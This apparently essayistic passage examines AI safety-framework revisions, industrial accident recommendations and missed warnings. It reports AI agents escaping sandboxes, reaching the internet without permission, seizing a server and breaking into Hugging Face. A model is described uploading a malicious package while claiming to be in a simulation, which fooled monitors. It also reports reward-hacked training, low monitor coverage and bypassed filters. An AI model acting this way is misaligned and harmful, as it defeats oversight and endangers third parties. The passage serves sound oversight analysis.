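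Anthropic says it will try not to lower its goals "because we simply can't execute". Outsiders cannot easily hold it to that, because they rely on the company to explain each change. But the log shows both the old and new wording, which is more than many companies provide when they change their safety policies.

### Changes that developers do not point out

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers leave such changes out of their own explanations. The study covers the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers. In these documents, developers promise to test their models for severe dangers and describe what they will do about the results. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and checked whether each material change appeared in what the developer had published about that revision.

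Eight of the revisions came with a changelog or an announcement. They contained 392 material changes:

- Developers clearly identified 140, or 36%.
- They mentioned 134, or 34%, only in general terms, for example by announcing that safeguards had become less prescriptive without listing which ones.
- They did not mention the other 118, or 30%, at all.

The remaining four revisions were all by xAI, which published no explanation for any of them.

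Google DeepMind changed its threshold for dangerous automation of AI research. The old version gave a doubling in the speed of progress as an example. The new one dropped the number, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but later made this optional, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned the change.

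About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, the share is just under half. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not claim that anyone hid them on purpose. People who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they added.

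The exact percentages are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification, and Zhu, who also designed the study, settled the disputed cases without a second human reader. Readers often disagreed about whether a developer had identified a change clearly or only in general terms. The share of changes not clearly identified also depends on the unit of counting, at 49% by document section and 64% by individual commitment.

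A marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion solves most of the problem. Anthropic published one for five of the seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, the February 2026 version that dropped its commitment to pause. The announcement of that version clearly identified 28 of its 86 material changes. It did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

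### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each framework update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed.

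Zhu points out that a company can justify a revision without listing everything in it. Developers did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but they show no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

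SB 53 also helps employees follow up on their own warnings. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on severe risks, and must send anyone who reports a danger monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. This resembles the Secretary of Transportation's duty to reply to the NTSB. A company can still disagree with the employee, but it must answer the report, and the employee will know if it hasn't acted.

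Once a law requires a company to follow its own framework, outsiders can accuse it of breaking the law as well as a promise. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, made this accusation against OpenAI in February 2026, after the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

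OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which this one could not. Whether OpenAI had complied therefore depended on what the published wording meant and on the results of OpenAI's own tests, which the public had no way to repeat.

### Outside auditors

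An auditor with access to the company could have examined those tests. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of AI developers from 2028. Internal auditors can do similar work, but they are company employees, and researchers cited by Zhu have argued that internal audit cannot replace third-party oversight. Others want to require developers to publish the main findings of outside audits, so that readers can check the auditors' work too.

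Anthropic has committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, with more access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this, including who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how to protect their independence.

Who pays for safety checks matters a great deal. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's shuttle managers bought their own safety services, and the safety staff stayed quiet. An evaluator has a similar reason to soften its criticism if an AI company can end its contract. A government could instead charge developers a fee and appoint the evaluators itself, though it would have to find people who understand the models and do not already work for a developer.

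Auditors also need a fixed standard. If they check a company only against its current framework, they will accept every weakened promise as the new standard. They should start by comparing the current framework with the version in force at the last audit.

Outside auditors can read things that an AI company has good reason to keep from the public, such as a full list of unrepaired weaknesses in its security, which would help a thief. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in 2026 without publishing instructions for exploiting them. But if an auditor finds 20 faults and returns a year later to find 15 still open, it needs to be able to say so publicly. Otherwise the company is under little more pressure than before.

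### Modest goals and guarded language

Critics of public deadlines argue that people choose easier goals when outsiders are watching. One of Anthropic's new goals is to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it decided not to. Almost any document would meet that goal. Another is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. Anthropic has removed some details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it has met such goals.

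Legal duties could strengthen this effect. A lawyer who had followed the Midas Project's complaint might well advise a company to promise less, or to replace "will" with "may". Staff may also shift effort from unpublished work to published goals, even if the unpublished work would remove more risk.

Publication could also make people write less frankly. Primatech already advises hazard analysis teams to write "consider" partly because a court might read their recommendations. The Columbia manager who called an argument for flying "lousy" in an e-mail might not have done so in a document she expected NASA to publish, and the investigators would then have known less about what she thought.

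Supporters can answer the first objection by letting outsiders set the goals. The FAA cannot swap a hard NTSB recommendation for an easy one. But investigators may still soften their recommendations to get agreement. EASA helps investigators during drafting and discusses their recommendations in advance, and it credits meetings with them for part of the recent rise in agreement. Agreement may have risen because the recommendations became more practical or because they became less demanding.

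A company can protect frank discussion by keeping it private and publishing only what it will do and by when. Anthropic gives the complete roadmap to all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so several thousand people could notice if the public version was misleading. The plant could similarly give the fire service and the operators the full register entry for the tank, including the fact that there is only one valve. The public would see that the plant has accepted an improvement to its overfill protection, that the deadline has moved from 30 September to 30 November, and that an outside inspector will check the work before the plant closes the item.

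## Whether closing a recommendation reduces the risk

An inspector who approves closing a recommendation to fit a second valve on a tank might be confirming that mechanics fitted the valve, that it works, or that the risk of a fire has fallen. Supporters of tracking treat a closed recommendation as progress. Critics reply that organisations often close recommendations on evidence that somebody did the task, so a high closure rate may measure little more than completed paperwork.

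### Done, working and safer

While the plant waited for the second valve, it lowered the tank's maximum fill level, cutting the yearly chance of a fire from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. In November, mechanics fitted the valve, its owner added a photograph to the register, and operators went back to filling the tank to the old level.

In this hypothetical case, the second valve fails one in 10 times it is needed, and a faulty sensor causes half of the first valve's failures.

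| Protection at the tank | Fill level | Chance of fire per year |
|---|---|---|
| One valve | Normal | 1 in 1,000 |
| One valve | Reduced | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two valves sharing a sensor | Normal | About 1 in 1,800 |
| Two valves with separate sensors | Normal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two valves with separate sensors | Reduced | 1 in 100,000 |

If the mechanics wired both valves to the old sensor, they completed the task, but a fault in that sensor now disables both valves. The tank is also more than five times as dangerous as it was the week before, because operators dropped the interim measure when the plant closed the recommendation.

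With separate sensors, the valve works, but the chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000 both before and after closure because the valve replaces an interim measure that gave equal protection. The plant still benefits because it can use the whole tank again and no longer relies on a supervisor to check the level every week. But a manager who reports that closing the item cut the risk by 90% is comparing the current risk with the risk before the interim measure.

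A photograph and a test can show that the valve is in place and works. To find out whether the risk fell, someone has to look at everything that protects the tank and everything that changed while the recommendation was open, such as larger deliveries or fewer operators, and the person responsible for the valve rarely has that job.

### The spare reboiler at Williams Geismar

In 2013 two people died at a plant in Geismar, Louisiana, after managers had recorded a half-finished safety recommendation as complete. The energy company Williams ran the plant, which made ethylene and propylene. On 13 June a reboiler, a heat exchanger that heats a distillation column, burst and exploded. Another 167 people reported injuries, nearly all of them contractors working on a plant expansion, according to the CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016).

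The column had two reboilers. In each, hot water flowed through tubes and boiled the propane in the surrounding shell. Originally both ran all the time, with open pipes to the column, so they were also protected by the relief valves at the top of the column, which opened automatically if the pressure got too high. But the water left an oily deposit in the tubes, and Williams had to stop the column to clean them. In 2001 it fitted valves that let staff shut off and clean one reboiler while the other ran.

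Shutting those valves also cut the reboiler off from the relief valves. Williams was supposed to review the change for hazards before making it, but began the review after the plant was running again. The reviewers worked through a checklist and missed the danger. Nobody answered the question on the start-up review form about whether the relief valves were lined up, and managers approved the form anyway.

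A hazard analysis team noticed the problem in 2006 and recommended that Williams "consider locking open at least one of the manual valves" on each reboiler. Plants do this with a car seal, which locks a valve in position.

| Date | What people found or recorded | What Williams did |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The reboilers might lack protection from high pressure | Accepted the recommendation to lock a valve open on each |
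| 2008 | An outside engineer warned by e-mail that the reboilers were unprotected | Created no new action, because the 2006 item would deal with it |
| January 2010 | Staff had locked a valve open only on the reboiler in use | Marked the 2006 item "Complete" |
| 2011 | The next hazard analysis listed locked-open valves on both reboilers as existing safeguards | Planned to correct a drawing that did not show them |
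| May 2012 | A records coordinator saw that the list of seals covered only the reboiler in use | Added a note saying so to the drawing, and marked the 2011 item "Complete" |

The reboiler in use needed the seal least, because its valves had to be open for propane to flow through it. The spare reboiler had closed valves, no seals and no relief valve of its own.

The team's misunderstanding of the plant probably contributed to the mistake. The contractor who led the 2006 analysis thought both reboilers ran at the same time, and if they had, locking a valve open on each would have been unremarkable. But one was a spare, and locking its valve open would have let it fill with propane, which is an odd thing to do to idle equipment. The CSB thinks this is probably why staff locked open only the valve on the reboiler in use. That looked sensible to anyone who did not know the seals were there to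 protect the spare.

By 2013 the spare reboiler had been idle for 16 months, and staff believed it contained only nitrogen. Propane had got in, perhaps through a leaking valve, and the reboiler had no instrument to detect it. On the morning of the accident, the flow of hot water through the working reboiler had dropped, and an operations supervisor went to find out why. He probably opened the hot water valves on the spare. The propane expanded until it filled the shell. About three minutes later the shell, rated for 300 pounds per square inch, burst at 674 or more.

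Marking the item complete did more harm than leaving it overdue would have done. If it had been listed as overdue, the 2011 team would have seen that a reboiler might be unprotected. Instead, the team relied on the tracking system, did not check the valves at the plant, and rated a burst from high pressure as "improbable". But an open item can also mislead people. In 2008, staff took no new action on the engineer's warning because they treated a planned repair as certain, although the item was already about two years old.

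Supporters of tracking can fairly say that Williams's mistake was to skip verification. Someone who went to the reboilers and checked them against the recommendation could have seen that the spare's valves were shut. Williams should also have done a review of the change and a start-up review when it added the seals, and either would have been another chance to notice. It did neither, probably because key operations staff did not realise that the change required them.

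After the accident, Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler. The CSB also asked the company to have an independent third party audit the plant's process safety, and has since closed that recommendation as acceptable.

### The blowdown drum at Texas City

Relief valves reduce the risk only if they discharge somewhere safe. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, operators overfilled a tower during the restart described earlier. Relief valves protected the tower from high pressure by releasing the flammable liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to collect it. The drum also filled up, and liquid shot out of its open stack and exploded. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers, some of which stood 121 feet from the drum. If an inspector had tested the relief valves the day before, they might reasonably have passed.

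The investigators judged that replacing the drum with a flare system, which burns off released gas, would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Cost discouraged the refinery's managers from making this change, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. In the 30 years before the explosion, 23 other workers had died at the site.

Soon after BP acquired the Texas City refinery through its merger with Amoco, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company's refineries, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Executives also told Texas City to cut its 2005 budget, although the site had serious safety problems. The CSB found details of the cuts' effects in documents including BP's own audits, reviews and e-mails.

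A closure rate is a poor guide to a hazard like the drum because a register counts only the recommendations that managers have accepted. If managers decide that a new flare system costs too much, they can leave it off the register, close every smaller item on time and report excellent progress while the drum stays in use. The CSB's Geismar investigation describes a plant that tracked the right recommendation but closed it wrongly. Better verification could have caught that error, but it would not have helped at Texas City unless somebody had first agreed to pay for the flare.

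By April 2025, recipients had successfully closed 25 of the 26 recommendations from the CSB's Texas City investigation, according to the industrial hygiene association AIHA (2025). This is good evidence that they did the work. To learn how much safer refineries became as a result, a researcher would have to compare accidents before and after the work and account for other changes over those 20 years.

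### Anthropic's missing filters

At Geismar, only one of two neighbouring reboilers had protection. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had a similar gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when they did not cover contractors paid to talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced around 133 million exchanges with the models, The Next Web reported, citing Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026.

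A setting meant only for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking anything. It had also turned off the logging of what they flagged, so reviewers would not have seen any flagged conversations from the contractors. An empty list of flags could have meant that nobody was misusing the models or that the filters were not working.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had typed. The results were as follows:

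- Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk.
- Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same platforms.
- Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
- Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random.

They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic also points out that most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that this matters because useful help with a biological weapon would probably take repeated exchanges over several weeks.

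This is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Someone could have spread a project over dozens of short conversations, none of which looked alarming by itself. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it can detect some dangerous projects only by looking at many requests together. The company also admits that, before April 2026, a person seeking such a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, many of which screened applicants poorly. Reading a random sample of the conversations that Sonnet 5 did not flag would help show how many it missed.

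Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms. In August the company changed that earlier rating to "low". The size of this change is hard to judge because, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether switching on the filters in April brought the risk back down.

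The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind. Switching on the contractors' filters closes only the gap that was found. A broader measure would be to list every way people can reach the models, send a harmless test message through each one every day, and raise an alarm unless the filters both block and record it. This could have exposed the contractors' gap within a day if the list had included their platforms.

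A second incident on those platforms shows that closure times can be misleading. Some contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If closure time were measured from when staff opened the item, the register would show 90 minutes and omit the two weeks of access.

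**Partial monitoring.** A company can also install a protection that works but covers very little. Anthropic uses AI models to look for misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, one of these monitors examines 25% of the potentially harmful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. A monitor that samples steps at random at the lower rate has about a 4% chance of examining at least one step of a 20-step incident and an 86% chance for a 1,000-step incident, but a record that says "monitoring installed" would be true in both cases.

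In one case, an employee's agents were outside this monitoring. Old instructions led the main agent to start others that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

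### Strong and weak actions

Some critics think closure is the wrong thing to argue about, because many recommendations would achieve little even if staff carried them out perfectly. Engineers rank safeguards from most to least robust in a hierarchy of controls.

| Kind of safeguard | How it protects people | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer design | Removes or reduces the hazard itself | Use a liquid that does not burn |
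| Passive | Works without anything having to move or switch on | A wall that contains a spill |
| Active | A device has to work when needed | A second shut-off valve |
| Procedural | A person has to do the right thing | Training, a warning sign or an operator at the gauge |

Industry guidance cited by the CSB gives planning figures of one failure in every 100 times a relief valve is needed, and one in every 10 for a car seal. These figures are generic, not measured at Geismar. By these figures, even if staff had sealed both reboilers correctly, they would have been relying on a safeguard about ten times as likely to fail as a relief valve.

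Williams had some support for its choice. The American Petroleum Institute's 2007 standard appeared to present a relief device and a procedural control as equivalent options, though it included a vague warning about procedural controls. The 2014 edition requires a relief device wherever closing a valve could push the pressure above the design code's limit. According to the CSB, another passage in the 2014 edition still contradicts that requirement.

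Stronger actions can also be easier to verify. The CSB thinks a recommendation to fit a relief valve to each reboiler would have been harder for Williams to misapply, because each valve would have been a new, fixed piece of equipment. Anyone could have counted the relief valves, whereas checking a car seal requires knowing which valve it belongs on, whether it should lock that valve open or closed, and why.

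Weak actions are attractive because they are quick. Suppose a plant has 40 recommendations, of which 4 are design changes and 36 are training sessions, reminders and new forms. Each design change takes 30 days and reduces expected loss by 10 units a year. Each of the others takes 3 days and reduces it by 0.25 units a year. One team does all the work.

| What the team does first | Days spent | Items closed | Share of total risk removed |
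|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 weak actions | 108 | 90% | 18% |
| Three of the four design changes | 90 | 7.5% | 61% |

A manager judging by closure rate would prefer the first team, although the second has removed more than three times as much risk in less time. Doing the weak actions first also delays all four design changes by 108 days, which adds about 12 units of expected loss. The weak actions together remove 9 units a year, so they would take more than a year to offset that loss.

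Critics of safety bureaucracy go further and say some safety tasks remove no risk but still use hours that could go to useful ones. An unnecessary weekly form might take a mechanic 20 minutes, or about 17 hours a year. If 30 mechanics fill it in, the plant loses about 500 hours a year, enough to do several of the jobs it says it has no time for. Such forms tend to accumulate because managers look responsible when they add one after an accident and could be blamed for the next accident if they remove one.

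Procedural actions can still reduce risk. At Geismar, the only procedure for starting the reboiler was a general one, last revised in 1996, which assumed that the hot water and the propane were the other way round. A correct procedure would have told the supervisor to open the propane valves before the hot water valves. That would have given the expanding propane a way out to the column and its relief valves, and might have saved both men's lives. Stronger safeguards need procedures too, because someone has to test a relief valve and reinstall it correctly.

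Procedures are quick to introduce, so a sensible rule would be to accept such weak actions on a severe hazard as interim measures and keep the recommendation open. Managers could close it once a stronger safeguard was working, or once they had recorded why none was feasible.

Managers can ask what accident would become more likely if staff stopped doing a task that may be useless. If nobody can name one, the plant could drop the task in half its units for a year and compare the faults found in each half. This trial suits a form that is supposed to catch common faults, but not a relief valve test, because the valve may be needed only once in 20 years and a year without trouble would not show that the test is unnecessary.

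### A study that could settle it

Accident investigations are good at showing how a closed recommendation can leave a hazard in place, but they cannot show how often this happens. Investigators went to Geismar because the reboiler exploded. Other plants may have made the same mistake with a vessel that nobody happened to heat, and others may have closed thousands of recommendations correctly and prevented accidents without anyone knowing.

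A company could find out with fairly little effort how often it closes recommendations wrongly. It could pick 100 closed recommendations at random and send someone who did not do the work to check each one at the plant. If 10 turned out to be incomplete or ineffective, the true share among all its closed recommendations would probably be between 5% and 18%. The checker should read the original finding first, because at Geismar a person who had read only the word "Complete" would not have known which valves to look at.

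It is much harder to find out whether better closure prevents major accidents, because they are rare. A standard formula gives the approximate size of study needed to compare two groups of plants:

n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here n is the number of plant-years needed in each group, and a and b are the yearly accident rates in the two groups. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 1 plant in 200 has a major fire each year and better closure halves that rate, a is 0.005, b is 0.0025 and n is about 9,400. With 500 plants in each group, the study would take 19 years.

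Researchers could count something more common, such as leaks of flammable material. If plants average one leak every two years and better closure halves that rate too, the study would need only about 94 plant-years in each group, or 47 plants for two years. The researchers would then have to show that these leaks were the kind that can lead to major fires. A plant could have fewer leaks from pump seals and still have a dangerous blowdown drum like the one at Texas City.

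How plants are assigned to each group matters as much as how many there are. As with DuPont's maintenance programme, researchers could mistake the effect of generally good management for the effect of the change they were studying. A company with 94 plants could avoid this by drawing lots to decide which half gets extra engineers and independent verification straight away and which half gets them two years later.

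The company would also need a third group to separate the effect of verification from the effect of having more engineers. Plants in this group would get the extra engineers but keep closing items as before. If they had as few leaks as the plants with independent checks, the extra staff would probably be the reason, and the company could spend the verification money on more mechanics.

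## Whether serious warnings can be told from harmless ones in time

Holds and vetoes only work if somebody recognises a serious warning while there is still time to act. Their supporters believe experienced staff can usually do this, and point to accident reports in which the warnings look obvious. Supporters of ranking are more doubtful. Investigators start with the accident and work back to related warnings, such as the 2008 e-mail about the reboilers at Geismar. The same staff may have received hundreds of other warnings that no accident followed, and investigators have little reason to read those.

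### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that one outcome was the real one judged it considerably more likely than those told no outcome. The two groups also differed on which facts mattered. The effect persisted even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

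Knowing that an accident happened changes which facts seem to matter, and this is a particular problem for investigators. The metallurgists' 2009 report now looks like the most important document the Richmond refinery received that year, but before the fire it was one of many requests for money and inspectors' time.

A warning that looks obvious in hindsight may also have been clear at the time. The metallurgists had described the type of corrosion, the sudden rupture and the large fire three years in advance. To judge a missed warning fairly, an investigator has to establish what staff knew on the day and what else they were dealing with.

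### The cost of screening

Suppose a company receives 200 warnings a year, of which 4 are serious, meaning that an accident could well follow if nobody acts. Staff escalate the warnings that worry them, which include 3 of the 4 serious ones and 10% of the 196 harmless ones. That makes about 23 escalated warnings, of which only 13% are serious. If the company stops work for two days to investigate each one, it loses about 45 days a year and still misses a serious warning.

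At the chemical plant, where an idle day costs £40,000, that comes to £1.8 million a year, or £600,000 for each serious warning caught. An overflow fire costs £20 million, so the stoppages are worth the money if an ignored serious warning has more than a 3% chance of ending in such a fire. The staff may still doubt their value, because about 20 stoppages will be unnecessary, and there is roughly a one in four chance that any ten in a row will all be unnecessary. Even a useful stoppage ends without an accident, so it can look like another false alarm.

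The company could escalate more warnings or fewer:

| Screening | Serious warnings escalated | Harmless warnings escalated | Share of escalations that are serious | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 4 | 3%, or about 6 | 25% | 16 |
| Moderate | 3 of 4 | 10%, or about 20 | 13% | 45 |
| Loose | 4 of 4 | 40%, or about 78 | 5% | 165 |

Moving from moderate to loose screening loses the company another 120 days of work a year and catches one more serious warning. The company could catch that warning and lose fewer days by shortening most of the stoppages. Suppose it screens loosely but first pauses work for only 30 minutes while a team examines the warning. If the team can clear 80% of the harmless warnings in that time, about 16 harmless warnings and the 4 serious ones go on to the two-day investigation. The company then loses about 41 days a year and catches all four serious warnings.

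This works only if the team never clears a serious warning by mistake. If it wrongly clears one a year, the company is back to catching three.

Under moderate screening, staff set aside 177 warnings, of which 176 were harmless and one was a serious warning they missed. After an accident, an investigator will read the serious warning but may never see the harmless ones.

### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

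The intrusion that led to OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 followed several warnings over about six weeks. The company gives this sequence in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board |
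| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation who were using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | After an internal server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
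| 7 July | The rebuilt server was back in use | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

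The June alert was probably the hardest to judge. The evaluation asks models to find and exploit security weaknesses, so some activity that looks like hacking is normal. OpenAI also sees a lot of milder cheating, and says that in most cases models look up answers on public websites or in old versions of a program. Staff who see this every week may not be alarmed by one more case. But the responders had also found the message board, which was not part of the task.

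By 5 July staff had proof that agents had taken over a server, so nobody had to predict whether the danger was real. The question was whether the repair was good enough to restart. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so it might have passed a quick test. A longer test, in which closely supervised agents spent several days trying to get out, would have been more likely to find the remaining weakness before OpenAI resumed its evaluations.

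OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The hindsight qualification fits May and June better than July. Some press accounts go further than the evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. One team had seen it happen, but the people who could have organised a response apparently had not heard about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is more accurate in describing several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

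### Two employees' emails

Other warnings did reach senior executives, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article republished in Business Standard. Months before the intrusion, two employees reportedly emailed the executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

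The New York Times saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, although the employees did not speak publicly. The emails also raise a different problem from the June alert. A warning that an agent may be dangerous is a prediction that may take days to check, whereas another person can confirm in an hour that a test has no monitoring. The executives' reply, as reported, gave a release date as the reason to continue and did not claim that the monitoring was adequate.

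It would help to know how many other security emails the same executives received and how many they acted on. If they fixed 30 gaps that spring and left this one, the emails are evidence of a bad decision about one risk. If they gave everyone the same answer, they were choosing which warnings to act on based on the schedule. The article suggests a wider pattern, because independent researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of flaws, some of which exposed employees' internal messages.

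OpenAI said in August that it was examining the processes and working practices behind its response. In October, a spokesperson answered the broader charge that the company puts speed first by telling reporters, "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express. Those pauses came after the intrusion, so they are weak evidence of how executives treated warnings in the spring.

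### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's planned remedies would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call. The company is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting around another company's security. The team in late May had seen agents communicating through the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Such a list would have required the team to report both, however minor they seemed.

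Automated monitors now examine the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to extend them to every case where a model can use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't clear the alert within 30 minutes of the page, they pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

On 27 June the responders could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had confirmed the activity behind it. They judged that the activity was not serious enough to stop for. The 30-minute rule would therefore have led to a pause, unless someone had cleared the alert by arguing that probing a network is normal in a hacking test. The list of severe behaviours is meant to settle such arguments in advance, so it may be more important than the time limit.

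OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause work, isolate a system and approve a restart. If the 7 July restart had required one named person's approval, that person could have asked the May team and the June responders what they had seen.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing the details of the incident. The claim also leaves out how many false alarms the same monitoring would have raised in those weeks. That number matters because responders who would carefully investigate two severe alerts a month would soon look for quick reasons to clear them if they got 50 a day.

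### Flags that reviewers dismissed at Anthropic

A quick check can miss a real problem, as happened at Anthropic. Its reviewers wrongly dismissed flags on some faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how many environments were affected. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing flags, and it expects to work more closely with the people who built the environments to make the monitors more accurate.

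Loopholes in training environments may add up, even when each one reasonably looks trivial among thousands of environments. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic has released, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment concentrated the faults far more than ordinary training would, so it provides little evidence about the harm from any single dismissed flag. It does suggest that reviewers should keep count of the flags they dismiss.

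Anthropic searched transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did, for cases of unauthorised access by the models. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a further set of transcripts. Staff examined those in August and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

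One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years to read them, so only an automated reviewer could do the job. But automated reviewers also make mistakes. In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they too accepted the simulation claim and missed the incident. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

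Anthropic also knew what kind of incident it was looking for in the large scan and could take weeks to find it, advantages that staff lack before an incident. It began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

### Near misses over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In its preliminary findings that March, the NTSB counted earlier near misses. From October 2021 to December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights. During that time, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

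None of those 15,214 encounters ended in a collision. Many were permitted, since controllers could let helicopter pilots watch for the airliner and keep clear of it. A controller who looked at any one encounter would have been right to expect that the next would not end in a collision. There were about 13 encounters a day, far too many to investigate separately.

But the FAA could have reduced the danger without knowing which encounter would end in a crash. The encounters all happened in the same small area, where a helicopter route passed close under the approach to a runway, and the 85 closest alone came to about two a month. After the accident, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of the route whenever that runway was in use, and the FAA did so. The same change would have removed much of the danger at any time in the previous three years.

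In its 2026 final report, the NTSB partly attributed the accident to the FAA's failure to review helicopter routes and the data it already had, and to its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision there. Tracking the recommendations might have helped get them acted on, but someone also had to be responsible for adding up the encounters in the data.

The count of close encounters also relies on hindsight, because the NTSB chose the airport and the distances that counted as close after the crash. To know in 2023 that 85 close encounters was alarming, the FAA would have needed the same count for other busy airports. Washington would have stood out if most of them had five, but not if several had 80 or 90 without an accident.

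### Competing explanations

People who study these cases explain the missed warnings in four main ways, and a company would need a different remedy for each.

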